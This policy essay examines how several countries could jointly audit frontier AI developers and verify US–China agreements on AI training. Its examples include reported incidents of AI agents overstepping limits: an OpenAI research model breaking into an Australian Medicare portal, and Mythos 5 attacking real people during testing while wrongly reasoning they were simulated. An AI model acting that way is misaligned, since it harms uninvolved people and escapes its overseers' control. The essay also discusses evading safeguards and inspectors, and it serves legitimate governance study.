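An American president can dismiss an American tester but not a British one, so a foreign government could supply the independent second auditor that is hard to secure through domestic safeguards. Auditors also need other countries' help because a frontier developer works under several legal systems and no single government can see everything it does.

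### Why one country's audit may not be enough

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, rents a data centre in Norway, employs a safety team in London and sells to customers in Germany. An American regulator is looking for 6 million missing chip-hours. It can order the company to produce its records, including those it keeps abroad, because American courts can compel an American company to hand over documents it controls anywhere.

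If the hidden run took place in Norway, though, the most trustworthy logs may belong to the Norwegian firm that owns the data centre, and an American order does not bind that firm. American inspectors cannot enter the data centre without Norway's consent. The engineers in London can decline an interview, and a German regulator may hold user complaints that American officials have not read.

The headquarters country can therefore get most of the documents but not all of the independent evidence. The documents may be enough for auditing a cooperative developer, but at AAL-4 auditors assume that the developer may be deceiving them, so the records outside the developer's control matter most.

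### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files.

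OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had seen personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

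Several governments had some connection to the breach, but none had a clear right to hear about it.

| Government | Connection | What it could have demanded before September |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The portal and its data | Records from its own agencies; OpenAI's records only with American help |
| United States | OpenAI's headquarters and staff | Documents and testimony, if prosecutors suspected a crime |
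| California | The same | An incident report, but for loss of control only if someone died or was injured |
| European Union | OpenAI's European customers | From 2 August, information about OpenAI's models, though its power over research models is disputed |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing of OpenAI's models | Nothing |

Australia had the strongest interest but one of the weakest positions. Australian rules on reporting data breaches mainly bind whoever holds the data, not an outsider whose software breaks in. To get OpenAI's logs, Australian police would normally have asked the US Justice Department for help under a treaty, and American officials would then have sought a court order. An agreement in force since 2024 lets Australian authorities send some orders directly to American technology companies, but they may not use it to target Americans, including American corporations.

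None of these routes would have helped in July, because the Australian government did not know about the breach. An auditor reading OpenAI's agent logs might have noticed it, but could have warned the government only if the audit contract allowed that. A cross-border audit therefore needs a rule on whom the auditors must tell when they find that a developer has harmed someone in another country.

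Albanese put pressure on OpenAI mainly through publicity. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reports that he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the delay, which he called "way too long". Australia was responsible for some of the delay after 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

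President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reports to the US government would help another country in Australia's position only if the government shared them.

### Four ways to share the work

Brundage and colleagues write that an AAL-4 audit may need "multi-jurisdictional representation" but do not describe how such representation would work. At least four arrangements are possible.

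| Arrangement | How it works | What it needs in law | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national audits | Each country audits the developer separately | A power or a contract in each country | A full audit for every country |
| Joint testing | Several authorities plan tests together and share results | Permission to exchange confidential information; usually the developer's consent | One set of preparations, but several groups with access |
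| Mutual recognition | One authority audits and the others rely on the result | A legal basis for relying on a foreign audit; comparable standards; a right to check the other authority's work | One audit, plus any local questions |
| One mixed team | People from several countries work under one lead auditor | A common mandate; export licences and clearances where needed; rules on who owns the findings | One audit, but a slower start and more people to vet |

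Suppose five countries each want to audit a developer. The part common to all five audits costs the developer $1 million, and each country's own questions cost another $200,000. Five separate audits would cost $6 million. With mutual recognition, the common part would be done only once, and the total would fall to $2 million.

Parallel audits also increase the chance of a leak. If each of five teams has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the developer's secrets, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent. But repeating the audit also makes it more likely that someone finds a hidden flaw. If each team independently has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. A country that relies on someone else's audit loses that protection and inherits any mistakes in the audit.

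Mutual recognition usually takes a long time to set up. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to work towards recognising each other's inspections of medicine factories. Congress had to give the American regulator clearer authority in 2012, each side had to assess the other's inspectors, and in 2017 the American regulator had to commit to sharing unredacted inspection reports. The United States did not recognise the inspectors of every EU member state until 2019.

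A regulator can also quickly stop relying on another country's reviews. Europe's aviation regulator had long relied heavily on American certification of Boeing aircraft, but after the 737 MAX crashes it insisted on its own review. It cleared the aircraft two months after the Americans did and added conditions. No government has agreed to accept another's audit of frontier AI in place of its own.

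Audit teams drawn from several countries work best under a shared law. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has supervised the largest banks in the euro area through joint teams of its own staff and national supervisors. Each team's coordinator generally comes from outside the bank's home country, which protects against national favouritism. An international AI audit team could do the same. But the bank supervisors all act under one EU regulation, whereas an American, a Briton and an Australian auditing OpenAI would have no common legal authority unless their governments created one.

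### What governments have tried

Governments have the most experience with joint testing. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed that their new AI institutes would work together. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June and shared its results with the American institute. Later that year the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published a joint report on each.

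Each institute ran its own tests of hacking, biology and software development, and the reports include both sets of results. The American testers gave o1 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 per cent, four challenges more than the best earlier model they tried, which solved 35 per cent. Both institutes found that known tricks usually defeated the safeguards they tested on the upgraded Sonnet. The developers took part voluntarily, so the governments needed no new statute, but the institutes could not have compelled them to stay.

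A wider network of institutes, founded in November 2024, has run three joint exercises. The first was a small trial by the American, British and Singaporean institutes on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone can download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up facts about a text it had been given.

The second exercise tested safety in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and six other members took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They gave two open models translated prompts in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. AI graders were useful for a first pass, but people still had to check their judgements. An audit by one English-speaking country could therefore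 miss failures that matter elsewhere.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents in relation to leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Participants used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on how to test agents rather than on how dangerous the models were.

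Test methods matter for mutual recognition because two honest laboratories can get different results from the same model. If an agent succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report 30 per cent, while one that allows three attempts and counts any success will report 66 per cent. A regulator that relies on a foreign result has to know which rule the testers used.

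The United States was a founding member of the network but is not listed as a participant in either later exercise. Britain's AI Security Institute names nine participants in the third, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. The governments with the least direct power over the leading American developers were thus doing much of the joint work.

### The network in 2026

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The United States remained a member and hosted the meeting in San Diego. In February, NIST (2026) wrote that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

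The network still had ten members when it met in Seoul in mid-2026 and completed its first guide to best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide is for third-party evaluators as well as governments. It covers how to choose benchmarks, how to draw out a model's full abilities, and which settings and logs to record so that others can compare results. The members plan to work on agents next.

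Canada's institute also argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation, except details that would help someone build a weapon or let a developer prepare for the test. Members of a joint audit would have to agree beforehand on what to publish. If Canada wanted to publish a method that the United States considered secret, the team might be unable to issue a report.

The network can make audits more comparable, which both mutual recognition and mixed teams require. It cannot make a developer hand over a model, and it could not have obtained OpenAI's logs for Australia, even though Australia is a member. Its guide covers evaluation, not auditing a whole company.

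### Which foreign governments got Anthropic's Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models have been the main test of whether foreign governments can examine a powerful American model. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The programme grew to about 200 organisations, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* names NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among those added.

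| Body | Access | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | An early Mythos model; Mythos 5 by July 2026 | Voluntary testing; no Mythos 5.1 before its launch |
| ENISA | Offered in late May; Mythos 5 in September | Defensive use only; no Mythos 5.1 as of September |
| NATO | Included in Project Glasswing | A programme for defensive security work |

ENISA's case shows how slow access can be even when a developer is willing. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the agency was about to join Glasswing. Anthropic and ENISA then spent months negotiating the nature and scope of the agency's access. The American export order of 12 June interrupted the talks. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. When the order ended on 30 June, Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved American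 organisations.

ENISA's terms are better suited to using a model than to auditing its developer. The agency can use the model defensively, to search European systems for weaknesses before criminals find them, but it is not entitled to Anthropic's training records or to a report on how well the company's safeguards work. The European Commission is planning a secure testing platform with ENISA and the Commission's own research centre, due by the end of 2026. The platform could support more thorough tests if developers supply their models.

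UK AISI has had deeper access, which has brought its own risks. In July, while the institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. A government that shares a dangerous model with a foreign tester has good reason to ask how the tester will contain it. The same question applies to domestic testers and to developers, since OpenAI's own model broke into the Australian portal.

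Nobody outside the government and the companies it has briefed can be sure whether the unpublished American framework restricts sharing with other governments. Conner listed this among the framework's open questions in October. In September a senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Stan reports that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is reasonable for a model that finds thousands of vulnerabilities, but it justifies only a short delay.

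Excluding UK AISI also deprived the United States of a capable tester. The Next Web reported that Brundage called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Another commentator cited in the report suggested that Washington might see foreign institutes that rely on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

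The administration dropped its request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again share new models with Britain before release. The Straits Times describes the change only for Britain, so other governments cannot assume it covers them. The administration could also reverse the decision without amending any law. Under the framework, officials also clear a developer's "trusted partners", so a foreign tester might still need American approval for some early access.

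British access to OpenAI's models has continued. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results for versions with their hacking safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers do not get. Tests published after a launch do not prove that the institute had the model beforehand. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the newest Mythos model is available only to organisations the company has vetted.

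### When one country forbids what another requires

Suppose the EU AI Office asks an American developer for technical documents about a model that the US Commerce Department has just placed under an export control like the one in June. Sending the documents to Brussels without a licence could be a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Withholding them could bring a European fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The EU AI Act has no general exception for foreign export law, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

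Moving the meeting to San Francisco would not help, because the deemed export rule would apply there. The Commission could instead appoint an American expert to read the documents in the United States and send only a conclusion to Brussels. The expert would still have to keep controlled details out of the report. Test results can pose the same problem, because export controls might apply to a model's outputs as well as its weights. Just Security describes this issue as largely unaddressed. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon component might need an export licence even if the model does not.

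European law can obstruct American auditors too. Conversation logs contain personal data, and under the EU's data protection law an order from a foreign court or agency is not by itself a valid reason to send such data abroad. A French blocking law also forbids people to hand over commercial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through official channels. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order French companies to produce evidence despite that law. The companies then faced conflicting legal obligations, much as an American developer would in the Brussels example.

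China's rules are stricter. Its Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving foreign law enforcement or judicial bodies any data stored in China without official approval. Its rules on state secrets and securities can also keep auditors' working papers inside the country.

China also restricts exports of technology. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation and speech recognition, to its catalogue of restricted exports, and companies need a licence to export them. The change came while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm.

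A foreign auditor can still query a Chinese model over the internet or download one whose weights are public, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. This gives the auditor roughly the access of an AAL-1 audit, without the internal documents. At higher levels, an auditor needs unpublished weights and training methods. If the catalogue covers them, a Chinese developer needs a licence before sending them abroad. The United States and China would then each control whether the other's auditors could see its own developers' most important evidence.

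Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The risk of prison under a foreign law for granting access is a good justification, but if auditors always accepted it, a developer could hide records by storing them in a country with strict secrecy laws. A fair report would state that the auditors could not check the developer's claim. It would not accuse the developer of concealment or assume that the missing evidence supports the claim.

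### The PCAOB and China

American and Chinese regulators fought over a similar problem for years. American law requires accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States to open their files to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), even if the firms are abroad. More than 200 Chinese companies were listed on American exchanges, but China refused to let the board inspect their auditors freely, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

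Other methods achieved little. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding working papers. The firms answered that Chinese law forbade them to comply. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request papers for investigations but did not lead to regular inspections.

In April 2020 the Nasdaq-listed Chinese chain Luckin Coffee disclosed that employees had fabricated about $310 million of sales. Both houses of Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act without opposition, and President Trump signed it that December. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years.

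Under the law, even companies that had done nothing wrong could lose their American investors because of their government's policy, so they all had a reason to press Beijing for a settlement. In December 2021 the board formally determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the SEC began naming the companies at risk.

The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. It had three main terms:

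- the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect
- its inspectors would see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out
- they could interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

Two weeks earlier, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Once they left, the inspectors would have less reason to look at audits of some of the most sensitive businesses.

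More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong. In December 2022 the board concluded that it had received full access, which stopped the countdown to the trading bans.

The inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in all four of the KPMG audits they examined and in three of the four PwC audits. Across all the firms the board inspected that year, about 40 per cent of audits had this problem. The eight audits are not a fair sample, because inspectors chose them partly for their risk, and a weak audit does not mean that the company's accounts were false. But the results show that the dispute was about more than principle. In 2023 the board also fined two PwC firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training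 tests on a large scale.

### What carries over to AI

The terms of the 2022 agreement would suit an AI audit well, because foreign auditors could learn little about deception if a developer's government chose which models they saw or blacked out the logs first. Inspectors under the agreement worked in Hong Kong rather than Washington, which also suggests a way around rules on moving documents. Auditors can read documents where the law allows and take home only what they need for their findings.

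The PCAOB also tested the agreement by sending inspectors to try to obtain what China had promised, and lifted its determination only afterwards. An AI regulator could likewise repeat a few of a foreign auditor's tests and read a sample of its files before recognising the audit.

Other features of these inspections do not carry over to AI audits. The board inspects accountants' files on past financial statements, and the secrets in those files are usually limited. An AI auditor may need to see weights and training methods that would be immediately valuable to a rival state. Inspectors also had decades of accounting standards to apply. They could wait 20 months between the law and the agreement, but an AI developer would have replaced the model under audit several times in that period.

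Market access gives governments much less leverage in AI. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, including $400 million (2 per cent) from Australia. If it thinks an Australian audit would expose secrets worth $1 billion, it will leave Australia rather than admit the auditors. Ten countries of that size acting together would put $4 billion a year at risk, giving the developer good reason to stay. The EU can exert similar pressure alone if it accounts for a fifth of the developer's sales. A common audit therefore gives smaller countries more leverage as well as saving them money, provided they agree in advance to exclude any developer that refuses it.

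Excluding a developer also protects a country less than delisting a company protects investors. Once a company leaves an American exchange, its accounts can no longer mislead most new American investors. But if Australia had banned every OpenAI product in May, the research model could still have broken into the Medicare portal in June.

Market access gives governments the least leverage between the United States and China. The leading American developers do not sell their models in mainland China, so the Chinese government cannot threaten to shut them out. Many of the best Chinese models have public weights that Americans can download and run without the developer's help, so a US sales ban would cost the developer little revenue and would not stop Americans from using its models. Neither government can use its market to make the other's developers accept inspections, so inspections would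 require a deal in which each government admits the other's inspectors.

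## Inspection teams for agreements between rival states

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company in either country will train a model above a certain size until both governments have seen safety tests of that company's previous model. Each country would have a reason to cheat, because a secret training run could give it a lead that the other discovered too late to match.

When rival states inspect each other's AI developers, a government may help its developers deceive the inspectors, whereas in a domestic audit it can order them to tell the truth. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for a case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and developers all work with their government to mislead the inspectors. An AAL-4 audit would then have to be reliable even if both the state and the developer were trying to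 deceive the inspectors.

China would have little reason to trust a team picked by an American developer or by Washington. When METR studied Anthropic, for example, the company could redact the report, and a Chinese official would assume that the missing parts were the important ones. The United States would not accept a team picked only by Beijing, because its members might collect trade secrets or make false accusations. This distrust also affects domestic law. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that countries may refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same.

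### Who picks the inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its model agreement of 1972, the agency proposes inspectors by name, and the host state may reject any of them without giving a reason, even after accepting them. The agency must then propose someone else, and if repeated refusals obstruct inspections, its director general can refer the matter to its governing board.

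Iran used this right in September 2023 to bar several inspectors. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He called the decision "disproportionate and unprecedented", but the agreement allowed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits when a member state can reject inspectors. A state can strike names from the list of inspectors in advance, but once it has been told of an inspection, it can no longer remove a listed inspector from that team. This prevents it from waiting to see who is coming and then rejecting the best chemist.

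Treaties also differ on inspectors' nationality. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American inspectors went to Soviet missile sites and Soviet inspectors to American ones. Each side knew its own inspectors would be thorough, and accepted the other's because the arrangement was mutual. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, instead bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team.

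Baker and colleagues expect a host country to trust third-party inspectors more than a rival's inspectors, who may want to steal information or sabotage equipment. But an international body takes longer to set up and has no spy satellites or informants of its own. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

An AI agreement could let each side nominate inspectors, including some from third countries, and let the other side strike a limited number each year, but none after an inspection is announced. The limit would have to apply to each speciality separately. Otherwise, if only five inspectors in a pool of sixty could analyse a model's internal workings, the other side could strike all five and leave a full team that could not do that analysis.

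### What the host may hide

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of a violation. The host cannot refuse outright, but it can use managed access, a set of rules for protecting secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The convention's annex on verification lets the host:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
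- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals or their traces are present
- let the inspectors choose only some of the buildings, at random
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the host has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is not a violation. For instance, a host that has covered a machine might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

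The same approach could work in a data centre. Suppose Chinese inspectors in Texas find that 4 million chip-hours went to a classified cluster. The American hosts could keep the screens off and cover the labels, but they would have to offer other evidence that nobody had trained a large model there, such as a count of the chips, readings from a power meter or an inspection of the cables between machines. A small chip count alone would not prove this, because the cluster might have been one of many sites sharing a large training run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will be able to spread a run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

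Nuclear inspectors have accepted similar substitutes for looking at an object, such as weighing it or measuring its outside. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI hardware away from military equipment, so they have less to hide from inspectors.

The convention's timetable would suit AI less well. The host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site, although they can monitor the exits well before then. Monitoring the exits can catch someone removing drums of chemicals, but a developer could erase files without anything leaving the building. The evidence would therefore have to be in tamper-evident logs before the inspectors set out.

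There is little experience of how managed access works in an actual dispute. Members have practised challenge inspections, but none requested a real one in the convention's first 28 years.

### Checking a secret object without revealing it

Under a treaty on dismantling nuclear warheads, inspectors need to confirm that the object in a container is a warhead without learning how it works. Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power dismantling one, and British experts played inspectors from a state that had none. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's nuclear material.

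The two countries also developed an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a container and compares it with agreed criteria. It shows the result as a green or red light and does not reveal the measurements.

The host fears that such a device records more than it shows, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. It helps if the two sides design it together from simple parts and make several copies, so that the inspectors can pick some at random to take apart. But a green light shows only that the object meets the criteria, which something other than a warhead might also meet.

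For AI, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre on neutral ground that both states would build, guard and monitor. It would work roughly like this:

1. While a developer trains or runs a model, equipment in its own data centre makes digital fingerprints of the code, data and model. Both states receive the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the contents.
2. The developer later sends the real files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
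3. Computers there check the files against the fingerprints, so that the developer cannot substitute a harmless model.
4. The other state's secret tests run on the files.
5. Both states learn the results, and the computers delete the files.

The double-blind test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 used a similar idea, but it ran on Google's own cloud. A neutral site would avoid that problem. Someone with physical access to the machines might still be able to defeat their protections, so both states would have to watch the hardware constantly.

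The scheme can check only what happens inside the monitored machines. A model that uses the internet while it works, such as an AI agent that browses websites and runs outside tools, would need additional checks.

Some judgements may also need a human assessor, for instance when an automated test gives an odd result. The assessor could examine the files at the neutral site and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". But the assessor would still remember what was in the files, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning assessors for some years from working for any government or leading AI company. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most circumstances.

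### When inspectors serve a spy agency

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Many of its inspectors were on loan from governments, and it relied on those governments for intelligence. Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, and the people best at finding hidden weapons often worked for intelligence agencies.

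Iraq accused the inspectors of spying. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence services had used UNSCOM's operations for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years.

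Iraq had obstructed inspections from the start, which also contributed to the collapse, and the spying and the obstruction made each other worse. Harack and colleagues cite research which found that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing the inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security services to foreign attack. A state with nothing illegal to hide may obstruct inspectors for the same reason, and they cannot easily distinguish it from a state that is violating the agreement.

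The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to his inspectors.

An AI inspectorate would need the same rule, because it would almost certainly need tips from national intelligence agencies. The IAEA has often learned of violations this way, according to Baker and colleagues. The inspectorate should also give its findings to all parties at the same time. If a Chinese inspector reported to Beijing first, the United States would have good reason to end the agreement, even if the report contained nothing improper.

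### What people would inspect and what hardware would report

An agreement to limit AI training depends on three facts, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a proposal by two researchers at this AI safety nonprofit: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Baker and colleagues turn the problem into four checks:

- the developer did the computing work that it declared, and not something else
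- that work followed the agreed rules
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work
- nobody has a large data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that the inspectors don't know about.

These checks cover only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. This spares universities and small firms, but the checks could miss the use of a dangerous model that is already trained, because running it may not take thousands of chips.

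Human inspectors cannot watch every chip. If a country had a million AI chips and an inspector could check 200 a day, one complete inspection would take 20 inspectors a working year. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors check all the hardware in a data centre once, return when the owner repairs something or the other state raises a suspicion, and make random visits. Escorts from the host state would accompany them, as in nuclear arms control.

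Hardware would handle the continuous verification. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks alone.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Versions exist, but are probably hackable |
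| Taps on the network | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Whether power use and other physical signs fit the declared work | Several technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees choose to report | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Violations that employees let slip | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
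| National intelligence | Whatever each state can find out alone | In use already; hard for others to check |

The verification layers that rely on people are the quickest to set up. Large AI projects also involve many potential witnesses. Google's paper on its first Gemini models, for example, listed 1,254 contributors. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and the number of witnesses may fall as AI takes over more of the work.

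The chip-based layer would give the most detail, but the inspecting state would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed or made. Researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of several leading companies' chips. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### How soon an agreement could be checked

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 which kinds of agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

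| Agreement | At once | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips, or knowledge of AI's risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The hypothetical agreement on training runs falls under the rules on data centres, so the United States and China could not have verified it in 2025. By one estimate, separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features inside AI chips would take years.

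The estimate of several months is probably too optimistic for the most precise devices. Baker and colleagues expect that close monitoring could require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. They also think states will be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. The two reports broadly agree that verification is possible, but they are not independent, since Miles Brundage co-wrote both.

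Neither estimate is based on a full trial. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to defeat a proposed system. An exercise between two friendly countries, like the one in Norway, would be a cheap way to start. Britain and Norway built their information barrier without waiting for a disarmament treaty.

Even a perfect inspection can only show that a state followed the rule as written. Inspectors might confirm that a model used less than the permitted amount of computing, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing, so the model could still be more dangerous than the negotiators expected.

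### The value of several teams

AAL-4 calls for several independent teams, and their independence matters more than their number. Suppose, for illustration, that three teams look for a hidden training run and each has a 0.6 probability of detecting it. If the teams are fully independent, all three miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one detects it with probability 0.936.

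If there is also a 0.2 probability that a shared weakness causes all three to fail, the probability of detection falls to 0.8 × 0.936, or about 0.75. For example, all three might rely on the same model of power meter, and the host might have found a way to falsify its readings.

| Arrangement | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| Three fully independent teams | 0.94 |
| Three teams, 0.2 chance of a shared weakness | 0.75 |
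| Ten teams, 0.2 chance of a shared weakness | 0.80 |
| Three teams, 0.1 chance of a shared weakness | 0.84 |
| Three teams, each with its own separate 0.2 chance of being blinded | 0.86 |

Adding seven teams raises the figure by only 5 percentage points, because no number of teams can bring it above 0.8 while the shared weakness remains. Halving the chance of that weakness adds 9 points with no new inspectors. If the three teams are each just as fallible but fail for different reasons, the gain is 11 points.

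States should choose teams that differ in their equipment, suppliers, employers and sources of information. An American team and a British team that used the same meters and the same intelligence would provide little more assurance than one team. It would be better for one team to analyse data from the hardware, another to interview staff, and a third to trace chips from the factory to the data centre.

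The teams also need to cover all four checks. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught. If three teams had a 94 per cent chance of finding a violation in a known data centre, but the inspectorate had only a 30 per cent chance of finding an undeclared data centre, a careful cheat would use an undeclared one and face about a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

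More teams also mean more false alarms. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of accusing an innocent state, the chance that at least one of three does so is 14 per cent. Requiring two teams to agree cuts this to 0.7 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of detecting a real violation from 94 to 65 per cent, even if the teams share no weakness.

One way to get most of both benefits is to let a single team's alarm trigger a closer inspection, but to require alarms from two teams before a formal accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest intermediate steps such as asking for clarification, using more intrusive methods for a limited purpose, and demanding a temporary pause at the data centre.

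### Espionage, slow diplomacy and the lack of an agreement

Inspectors from a rival state may learn secrets by accident. Harack and colleagues reply that a person walking through a data centre sees mostly what the inspection is meant to check, such as the building's layout, the number of machines and the cabling between them. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where they kept nuclear weapons.

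These replies are convincing about inspectors who count chips, but less so about those who examine models or training methods, because a single idea they remember could be very valuable. An agreement would be easier to reach if people checked the hardware and machines checked the models.

Monitoring devices could also be used to spy, or to sabotage the chips they are attached to. Both states can guard against this by agreeing on a simple, public design and taking apart a random sample of the devices. Some proposals would also make chips stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue. This would help enforce an agreement, but it could also let one state switch off the other's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

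Diplomacy may also be too slow for AI. Negotiators took decades to solve the verification problem for chemical weapons, and the verification protocol for the 1991 START nuclear treaty is 500 pages long. Baker and colleagues answer that a severe shock can bring rivals together relatively quickly, citing the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis.

The history after that crisis only partly supports this. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union completed a treaty banning most nuclear tests after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. They reached agreement quickly by exempting underground tests, the part that needed inspectors. They did so mainly because they could not agree on inspections. Moscow had offered about three inspections a year, and Washington wanted at least seven.

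Governments can do much of the slow work before they negotiate an agreement. They can test monitoring devices, train inspectors and record where new chips go. They can also write rules about chips and data centres, which change more slowly than models do.

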